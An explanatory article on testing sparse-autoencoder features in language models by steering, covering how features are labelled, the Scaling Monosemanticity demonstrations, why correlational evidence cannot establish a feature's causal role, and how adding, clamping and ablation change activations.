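# Testing interpretability features by steering: how amplification experiments work and what they show

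## Features, activations and the practice of steering them

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A list of several thousand activations is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in that space that researchers propose stands for one concept or function, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers usually find features by training a second network on the activations of the first, and they name each feature after the texts on which it is strongest.

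Steering is a common way to check whether a feature's name is right. The experimenter changes the model's activations along the feature's direction while the model runs, often well past any strength the feature reaches on ordinary text, and looks at the output. If amplifying a feature thought to represent a bridge makes the model write about the bridge, that is evidence for the name. The strength of this evidence depends on details of the experiment, including where in the model the activations are changed.

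### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way of describing this computation that interpretability researchers have widely adopted. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token itself. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back.

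Two kinds of component do the reading and adding. Attention heads read the streams at the current position and at all earlier ones, and in this way they carry information between tokens. The multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), with $h_i$ for the stream at position $i$, the MLP step is

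$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i).$$

Each component's output is added to a shared sum, so it can affect any later component, even one many layers on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this property to define the connections in a model's computational graph. The same property makes steering easy. When an experimenter adds a vector halfway through the model, it joins the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs in the sum that all later layers take as input.

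### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons tend to be poor units to study, even though they are the obvious choice. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small transformer and described one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

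A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a network with two layers, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. The best-known example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The first layer, the encoder, takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for each feature $i$:

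$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is the feature activation, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from these numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}.$$

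Here $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes per unit of activation. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty proportional to the total feature activation, which keeps the number of active features small. Templeton and colleagues rescale each decoder direction to length one and multiply the feature's activation by the original length, so a feature with a rescaled activation of 6 contributes a vector of length 6.

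The encoder and decoder use different weights. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature's label is based on the encoder's output, while steering moves the model's activations along the decoder direction. Researchers therefore still need to check that both correspond to the same concept, though it is natural to expect that they do.

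Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance is reconstruction error, which none of the SAE's features describe. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

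This training procedure uses no information about the model's later computation. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore pick up structure in the text that has no bearing on how the network works. They also note that a feature's effects on later computation can serve as an independent check, because those effects played no part in finding the feature.

ReLU has no upper limit, so a feature has no largest possible activation, only a maximum on a given body of text. Templeton and colleagues take the maximum over the SAE's training text and express steering strengths as multiples of it. If a feature's maximum on that text is 8, an amplification level of 10 sets its activation to 80, far above any value in the data. The unit also depends on the choice of text. Their SAE training data contained no conversations in the chat format used by Claude, although they steered on prompts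 in that format.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a dictionary of numbered features. To find out what feature 31,164,353 of the largest SAE might stand for, Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most and found that its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each feature they discuss, they show examples from the twenty texts that activate it most.

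Nobody can read twenty texts for each of several million features, so language models do much of the labelling. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of tokens on which a feature was active and had it write an explanation. Claude then used only that explanation to predict how active the feature would be on tokens it had not seen. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

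A feature's label can seem more accurate than it is when checked only against the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that respond to several concepts appear to respond to only one until someone examines their weaker activations. When their own feature for Arabic script had an activation above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens it was active on were Arabic script, but the share fell to 25 per cent where the feature was barely active. They therefore had a human annotator score samples from the whole range between zero and the maximum activation.

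### The demonstrations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

For each feature they studied closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two claims. The first, specificity, is that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. The second, influence on behaviour, is that intervening on the feature's activation produces relevant behaviour downstream.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested specificity on four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand activations of each on a scale from 0 (the label was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identified the activating text). Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. It was harder to measure whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. As a basic check, the researchers ran the opening sentence of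 the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model under study in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in each one.

To test influence on behaviour, the researchers clamped features, fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value regardless of its original value. This differs slightly from adding a constant vector. They clamped the feature at every token position and let the later layers run on the altered stream. With the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it would normally have answered that it was an AI model and had none, but Anthropic's May 2024 summary quotes the steered reply as "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". With the transit infrastructure feature at 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise contained none.

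Experimenters can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs. This subtracts the feature's decoder direction from the residual stream. One feature was active across a wide variety of chat prompts and, judging by its activity in ordinary text, seemed to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant. Clamping it to minus 2 times its maximum changed the model's answer to "Who are you?" from a paragraph about an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic to "I am a person who is here to help you."

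Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature most carefully, narrowing down its label before steering it both up and down. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on correctly spelt code that divided by zero. The researchers then gave the model a correct Python function for adding two numbers and a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature at 3 times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message in which Python could not add one integer to another. In another test, the function contained the misspelt name, so the call should have failed. With the feature at minus 5 times its maximum, the model printed 3, as if the code worked. When the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of input, the model rewrote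 the function with the name spelt correctly. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

A feature for addition produced a similarly precise change. The prompt asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. With the feature at 5 times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments.

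These results are persuasive because the experimenters intervened where the features were inactive. They had chosen the bridge label by looking only at texts on which the feature was active, so asking about the model's physical form tested the label on a case that had played no part in choosing it. The prompt contained nothing about bridges, so it could not explain the answer. If the feature had been a mere by-product of reading about the bridge, and no later layer used its direction, turning it up should have had no bridge-related effect. Templeton and colleagues call the steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match the way the model uses the features. Anthropic states more bluntly in its summary that the results validate that the features causally shape behaviour and are not only correlated with concepts in the input.

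This seems right for the bridge and addition features, at least as a claim about what the direction can do. A random disturbance is unlikely to make a model name one particular bridge, or add where it should multiply and then describe the multiplication as a sum. The evidence is weaker for the assistant feature. Many kinds of damage to a chat model might stop it from introducing itself as an AI, and Templeton and colleagues offer the result as one piece of support for what they call a speculation.

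All of these are selected cases, and the evidence is qualitative. Templeton and colleagues chose their first four features because they had straightforward interpretations, and state that they are not representative. They drew features at random only to measure how well labels fitted activations. The steering results are individual outputs shown next to unsteered ones, at an amplification level that differs from feature to feature (they typically tried values between −10 and 10). Such examples can establish that features with predictable effects exist in a large commercial model, which was a new finding in 2024, but not what share of the 34 million features would behave the same way.

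Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) had already steered a network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, a design that predates the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy. When they fixed the unit at +1 or −1, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match, although the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. Bricken and colleagues did the same with their Arabic-script feature. They prompted their small model with the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its maximum observed value, and found that the samples matched the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, set features to several times their maximum observed values.

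### Testing an interpretation and controlling a model

People steer models either to test an interpretation or to control the model's behavior, and the same intervention can succeed at one and fail at the other. If someone has proposed that a direction stands for a concept, steering shows whether the direction has the effects they would expect. Steering for control might aim to make the model more honest or less inclined to flatter.

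For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Its answers strongly supported the feature's label, even though the model was nearly useless as an assistant.

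Steering can be useful even when nobody knows what the vector represents. An engineer who wants politer answers can use any vector that reliably produces them, and will judge it by how often it works, how it affects the rest of the output, and whether a sentence in the prompt would have achieved the same result more easily. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that a label for the vector is correct. For that, steering has to change the output in a way that the label predicts and rival explanations do not, even if the steered text isn't useful.

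Templeton and colleagues treat their steering experiments as tests of features. They write that they wanted to establish that features have the expected causal effects, and that they had not rigorously compared features with other steering methods. Amplifying a feature to check whether its label is accurate is a test of this kind. Results about how well a feature controls a model are relevant to that test only insofar as they help confirm or rule out an explanation of what the feature does.

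## Why activation data cannot show what a feature does

A feature could be active on every prompt that a model refuses and inactive on every prompt that it answers, yet play no part in the refusals. A researcher who looked only at activations would still label it "refusal". This could happen if earlier layers write the same information into the residual stream along two directions, and the layers that produce the refusal read only one of them. If the feature lies along the unread direction, removing it leaves every refusal in place, and amplifying it on a harmless request does not cause a refusal.

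Researchers collect correlational evidence by running a model on ordinary text and recording which activations and outputs occur together. For interventional evidence, they change an activation and record what happens to the output. Top-activating examples are correlational evidence, and so are scores for how well automated labels predict activations. Such evidence can suggest what a feature represents, but not how modifying the feature "propagates through the rest of the model" (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026).

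Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even a large amount of correlational evidence does not, in general, make intervention unnecessary.

### Two coordinates that always agree

Their simplest example has an activation vector with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every natural prompt. If $X$ is a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt, the activation is $(X, X)$. The model's output depends only on $x_2$:

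$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2.$$

We can fit a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from activations. Here the probe is a linear regression of the output on $x_1$. Whenever $x_1$ is higher by 1, the output is higher by 1, so the coefficient is 1 and the fit is perfect. If we used this coefficient as a forecast, we would expect adding 1 to $x_1$ to raise the output by 1.

On a prompt where $X = 3$, adding 1 to $x_1$ alone changes the activation from $(3, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$. The output stays at 3, so the intervention has no effect. More natural prompts would not have corrected the regression's prediction, because they would all have given the same coefficient. The regression describes natural prompts correctly, but on those prompts $x_1$ never changes without $x_2$, whereas the intervention changes $x_1$ alone.

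### What natural inputs leave open

To generalise the example, Guo and colleagues first define the quantity that correlational evidence would have to reveal. Let $H$ be the activation on a prompt, $F(H)$ the output and $\Delta(H)$ the vector that an intervention adds. The intervention attribution is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Multiplying it by the added vector gives the effect the intervention would have if the output kept changing at that rate, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Attribution therefore approximates the effect well when the change is small. In the example, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the added vector is $(1, 0)$, so the attribution is 0.

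The proof starts from the activations that natural prompts produce. The differences between these activations span a set of directions, $V$. In the example all activations lie on one diagonal line, so $V$ contains only the direction $(1, 1)$ and its multiples. The next step is to pick a direction at right angles to $V$, such as $(1, -1)$, and to add to the model a term that varies only along it:

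$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every natural prompt, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so $F_t$ gives the same output for every value of $t$. Any statistic calculated from activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a probe coefficient or a ranking of examples, is therefore also the same and cannot distinguish these models. But adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by $t$. This intervention has no effect if $t$ is 0, the effect implied by the probe coefficient if $t$ is 1, and the opposite effect if $t$ is −1.

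More generally, the observations are compatible with an attribution of any size and either sign unless the average vector that an intervention adds lies inside $V$. Guo and colleagues assume that adding a linear term to a possible model always gives another possible model. The conclusion would not follow if such terms could be ruled out on other grounds, but a limit on how sharply the gradient may change does not rule them out.

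How much this matters in practice depends on how many directions natural activations vary along. If they varied along every direction, $V$ would be the whole space and the theorem would leave nothing undetermined. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues found that over 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering vector lay outside $V$. The figure is that high largely because of how they grouped their prompts. No group had more than eleven, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions out of thousands, so almost any vector would have lain mostly outside $V$. They make no claim about the dimension of natural activations in general. The theorem is a serious obstacle for anyone working from a modest set of prompts, but how serious it would be with unlimited text is an open question.

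A researcher with access to the model's weights can get around this limitation by computing the gradient. The gradient shows how the output would respond to activations slightly different from the natural ones, information that the observations lacked. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that developers use in training.

### Three sources of error in a probe's forecast

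Even with plenty of data, a probe's coefficient can be a bad guide to an intervention. Guo and colleagues write $\rho(\Delta)$ for the probe-implied change, which is the probe's coefficient multiplied by the average amount that the intervention moves the quantity the probe reads. They then split its distance from the attribution into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

The Stein residual, $s$, can arise when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. A straight line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points, so the value implied by the probe is a third of the attribution. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activation or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

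The omitted-variable term, $c$, accounts for the entire error in the $(X, X)$ example, where the probe attributes the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. In a language model, the omitted variables include other features that tend to be active alongside the one under study. They also include other token positions, since a probe that reads only the last token cannot detect a change made earlier in the prompt.

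The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, matters when the size of the intervention varies between prompts, as it does in ablation, which removes a large contribution where the feature is strong and nothing where it is inactive. For example, suppose the activation $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is $x^2/4$. Ablation changes the activation only when it is 2, which is where the output is most sensitive to it. The probe multiplies the average slope of 1/2 by the average change of −1, which gives an implied effect of −1/2, while the attribution is −1. When steering adds the same vector on every prompt, this covariance is zero.

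The last example also shows a weakness of attribution. Changing the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the other prompt does not change, so the real average effect is −1/2. The probe happens to be right, but the attribution is twice the real effect because it extends the slope at 2 down to 0. Gradient attributions are therefore also predictions that need to be checked against real interventions.

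### Forecasts against interventions in four models

Guo and colleagues made that check on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a published SAE for the residual stream at one layer. They wrote eleven tasks with short, definite answers, including capitals of countries, antonyms, the last letters of words, two-digit subtraction and identifying which of two named people received an object. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens, because a probe fitted across all prompts would mostly have learned to tell one answer from another.

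They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. They chose the features with FDFI, which ranks them by how much they help predict the output and allows for correlations between them. For each chosen feature, they fitted a probe on the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction at the final token. They then compared the probe's coefficient with the attribution of adding one unit of that direction at the same place.

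The median attribution was between 2.8 and 4.6 per cent of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise alone could produce a small ratio, since a coefficient estimated from few prompts can be large by chance. The researchers therefore simulated data in which the two quantities were equal apart from noise. The typical simulated ratio was between 6.7 and 22.6 per cent, and for every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one. The evidence about individual features is weaker, since a test of each feature on each task detected a gap between the two quantities in only 227 of 756 cases.

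The researchers tested both forecasts by steering. For 380 combinations of feature and task, chosen for their large probe coefficients, they moved the activation by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient in all 380, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Attribution matched steering almost perfectly, which is expected because a gradient should predict the effect of a tiny step. The match mostly held when the activation moved by its maximum value, but failed for most features at five times that.

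Ablation is a harder test, since it removes a feature's whole contribution at every token but the first. Where an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a zero as a wrong sign. The probe's low scores therefore mostly reflect cases where it made no prediction, not cases where it predicted the opposite sign. Under steering, the coefficient and attribution had the same sign in 114 of the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero.

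Probes that average over all positions in the prompt catch most of these missed effects, but they still overstate the effect of ablation, typically by a factor of roughly 3 to 18. On this evidence, when a probe detects an effect, its direction is fairly reliable but its estimated size is very unreliable.

In one example from the experiments, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 for this task raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues chose the example only from tasks where attribution had done better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

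### A truth probe and the features inside it

A probe can track something the model uses and still give weight to features that hardly affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. The researchers ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between the two words was to their activations. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

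They then ablated features and counted how often the answer flipped. Ablating the sixteen features that appeared in both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating a larger set of 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not happen because its output had broken down. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than the shared features did, so a researcher who judged features by their effect on the probe would have thought the probe-only features were more important.

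The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Alignment with the probe is clearly better than nothing, but it doesn't pick out the features that carry the probe's effect.

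### Labels that fail when researchers intervene

The same problem affects written labels. Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels on new sentences, drawing them at random from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the expressions their labels covered, and only half of the expressions that activated them fitted the label.

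Labels this poor could get top scores because GPT-4's scoring used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but random texts rarely contain "2001", so the scoring would almost never detect the mistake.

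Better sampling can fix that fault, but it cannot show whether the model uses the neuron. To test that, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and locations, using larger and larger groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answers about as often as random groups did, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better.

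Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had far larger effects than either. So the correlational data here did contain useful information about causes, much of which was missing from the labels. Using single neurons probably also contributed to the failures. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, so these failure rates may not carry over to SAE features.

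Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both SAE features and neurons, and scored each description separately on inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not. For outputs, the researchers generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A second language model then had to pick the set that fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

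Descriptions based on top-activating texts usually scored higher than the alternatives on tests of a feature's inputs and lower on tests of its outputs. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge matched them to the correct steered text 49 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on the words that amplification made more likely reached 55 per cent, but they had an advantage because they came from the same kind of intervention as the test. A third method reached 57 per cent without any intervention. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then describes the highest-scoring words. The descriptions based on top-activating texts lacked information about a feature's effect on the model's output, and some of that information is available from the weights.

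Descriptions of a feature's input and output can differ without either being wrong. In one example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, they judged 41 per cent similar and found no clear relation in 13 per cent. In most of the rest, the output description was broader than the input description or added a different aspect of the feature. The researchers acknowledge that the judging was noisy, and a score of 49 per cent is well above chance. Labels based on activations carry some information about a feature's effects, but not enough to replace testing them.

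Interventions can also reveal effects that a feature's label doesn't suggest. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering features for known concepts in two small models raised the intended concept but also shifted others that should have stayed the same. The study measured these shifts with probes, so it doesn't show how much they would affect generated text.

### An audit with known features

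In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to say whether a failed test reflects a bad label or a bad SAE. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by building a tiny network whose features were known. The network had only 8 dimensions for 32 features, and it learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one and a deliberately poor one, and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. Bal measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors, and ignored its sign, as is usual. A true feature counted as recovered at 0.90 or above.

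The test was to present one true feature alone, ablate its match in the SAE and see whether the output changed. In the first run, 17 of 22 matches in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one were inert. Ablating them had no effect because they were never active when the true feature was present. Bal's abstract describes the 17 as 77 per cent of the features that passed the threshold, but the body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it. A second run controlled the sources of randomness and gives a fairer count. Among recovered features, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. All five had a similarity of at least 0.98, and the two in the good SAE were above 0.999.

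These near-perfect matches failed because the network had stored pairs of true features on the same axis, pointing in opposite directions, and the good SAE covered each of these axes with a single feature. True features 1 and 8 were one such pair. Since an SAE's encoder never outputs a negative value, the SAE feature on their axis was active whenever true feature 1 was present and never for true feature 8.

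When Bal steered the SAE feature from the same match by forcing it to a negative value, the output for true feature 8 rose by 310 times the average movement of the other outputs. Activation data would suggest that the SAE feature had nothing to do with true feature 8, yet steering it was a very effective way to control that feature's output. This is the reverse of the refusal feature at the start.

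Bal nearly missed this because the first version of the steering test always pushed the matched feature in the positive direction. On a check model where the match pointed the opposite way, this drove the output into the range that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Without further checks, the direction would have appeared to have no influence. An intervention can therefore produce a false negative as convincing as a false positive from a correlation, and a result of exactly zero is a reason to check the sign and whether the feature was active.

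The audit shows that such cases can arise in an ordinary SAE, but it is far too small to estimate how often they do. The controlled version covers 22 features and one training run per SAE. Bal also tried the method with 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 cleared a lowered threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 was inert.

### Finding candidates

Defenders of correlational scores can reply that the scores are useful even if they aren't proof. An SAE may have millions of features, and steering each one on a wide range of prompts would take a great deal of compute. Activation statistics take much less and can narrow down which features to steer. Guo and colleagues agree that discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates.

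Much of the evidence above supports the reply. Huang and colleagues used correlation with the relevant words to find neurons that changed the model's answers. In Bal's good SAE, among matches that were active at all, those more similar to the true feature tended to have more specific ablation effects (similarity correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of specificity). Tiwari and colleagues also tried choosing features by how much they contributed to the truth probe's reading on actual statements, which depends on activations as well as alignment. Sixteen features chosen this way flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly three times as many as the sixteen best aligned with the probe, and the method used no information about the model's output.

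The reply is weaker for poor SAEs, where researchers most need a warning. In Bal's degraded SAE, the correlation was only 0.47. A shortlist based on activation records can also leave out features that do activate on other prompts, so researchers never steer them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as dead and wrote new prompts based on the words that each feature's direction promoted. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of these features activated on at least one prompt.

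*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates the evidence for different claims about features. Performance on new data, compared with a sensible baseline, is moderate evidence that a feature helps to predict something. For the claim that the model uses the feature, the survey rates features being active together as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. The intervention establishes what the altered activations do but leaves some doubt about the model's normal computation.

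## How the intervention changes the model's activations

In a steering experiment, the layers up to the chosen one run as usual and produce a residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at each token position. The experimenter's code replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with a new vector $\mathbf{x}'$, and every later layer runs on $\mathbf{x}'$. The model then produces probabilities for the next token, the code picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats, usually with the intervention still in place.

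Steering therefore affects the output in two ways. It alters the streams directly, and it puts words into the text that the model later takes as input. Those words remain even if the experimenter stops steering.

### Adding, clamping and multiplying

Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, $f$ its activation at the current token and $f_{max}$ its maximum activation. The simplest way to calculate $\mathbf{x}'$ is to add the same vector at every token:

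$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma f_{max}\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\gamma$ is the amplification level. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives this as a common form of feature steering, with a single coefficient in place of $\gamma f_{max}$. Adding doesn't use the SAE's encoder at all. Clamping does, because it has to read $f$ before it can bring the feature to a target value $c$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

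An experimenter can also multiply whatever activation is already there by a factor $m$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (m - 1) f\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Suppose the feature's maximum is 4, its activation at the current token is 1.2 and the experimenter wants a level of 2. Adding twice the maximum displaces the stream by 8, which brings the feature's total contribution to 9.2. Clamping to twice the maximum displaces it by only 6.8, since 1.2 is already present. Doubling the current activation displaces it by 1.2. The same calculation for other starting activations gives these displacements:

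| Activation before steering | Adding 8 | Clamping to 8 | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

"Steered at twice the maximum" could describe either of the first two methods, and "amplified twofold" could describe any of the three. Readers can't compare two such results until they know which formula each experiment used.

Adding and clamping have the same effect while the feature is inactive. They differ once it becomes active, which steering often causes, because a model that has started writing about a bridge will activate its bridge feature on its own words. Adding then increases the natural activation by the full steering amount, while clamping sets the activation to the target, even if that means lowering it. Clamping also gives every token the same activation, so later layers can no longer use the feature to tell which words were about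 the bridge.

Multiplying a feature's activation by $m$ does nothing on a prompt where the feature is inactive, so it could not have produced the demonstrations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It tests the narrower claim that the model would do more of something if the feature were stronger where it is already active. If a feature is rarely active, the average effect over many prompts may be close to zero even if its direction is powerful. Setting $m$ to 0 has the same effect as clamping the feature to 0, which is ablation.

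Clamping sets the feature value that the decoder uses, but the encoder may compute a different value from the modified activations. For example, clamping a feature from 1.2 to 8 moves the activations by 6.8 along $\mathbf{d}$. If the encoder weights for this feature have a dot product of 0.7 with $\mathbf{d}$, the encoder's value rises by only about 4.8, to 6.0.

### The reconstruction error

In practice, clamping code often edits the full list of feature activations and runs the decoder on the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps, following the method of Templeton and colleagues. The code first computes the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the error it leaves:

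$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

It then sets the chosen feature to $c$, decodes the edited list to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f)\mathbf{d}$, and adds $\mathbf{e}$ back. Since $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}$, the result is $\mathbf{x} + (c - f)\mathbf{d}$, the clamping formula above.

Without the last step, the later layers would receive

$$\mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{e},$$

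and any change in the output would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of losing $\mathbf{e}$. The loss can be large. A reconstruction that accounts for 65 per cent of the variance, the minimum that Templeton and colleagues report for their SAEs, leaves an error whose typical length is 59 per cent of the activations' typical distance from their mean (the square root of 0.35). That could rival the steering itself in size. An experimenter who does leave the error out should at least compare the steered output with that of a model running on the unedited reconstruction, because a comparison with the original model would credit the feature with damage done by the SAE.

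Adding a decoder vector leaves the original stream in place, which avoids the problem caused by substituting an edited reconstruction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives this as the reason for using decoder vectors directly.

### Decoder vectors that are not unit length

Some SAEs have decoder vectors of varying lengths. If the raw decoder vector $\mathbf{w}$ has length 0.5 and the raw maximum activation is 4, the feature never contributes a vector longer than 2 on the sample text. Steering at twice the maximum should then add a vector of length 4. An experimenter who rescales $\mathbf{w}$ to length one but keeps the raw maximum will add a vector of length 8 and still report it as twice the maximum. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by counting the decoder vector's length as part of the activation. They also rescale the model's activations before training the SAE, so a steering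 vector calculated in the SAE's units needs to be converted back to the model's scale before it is added.

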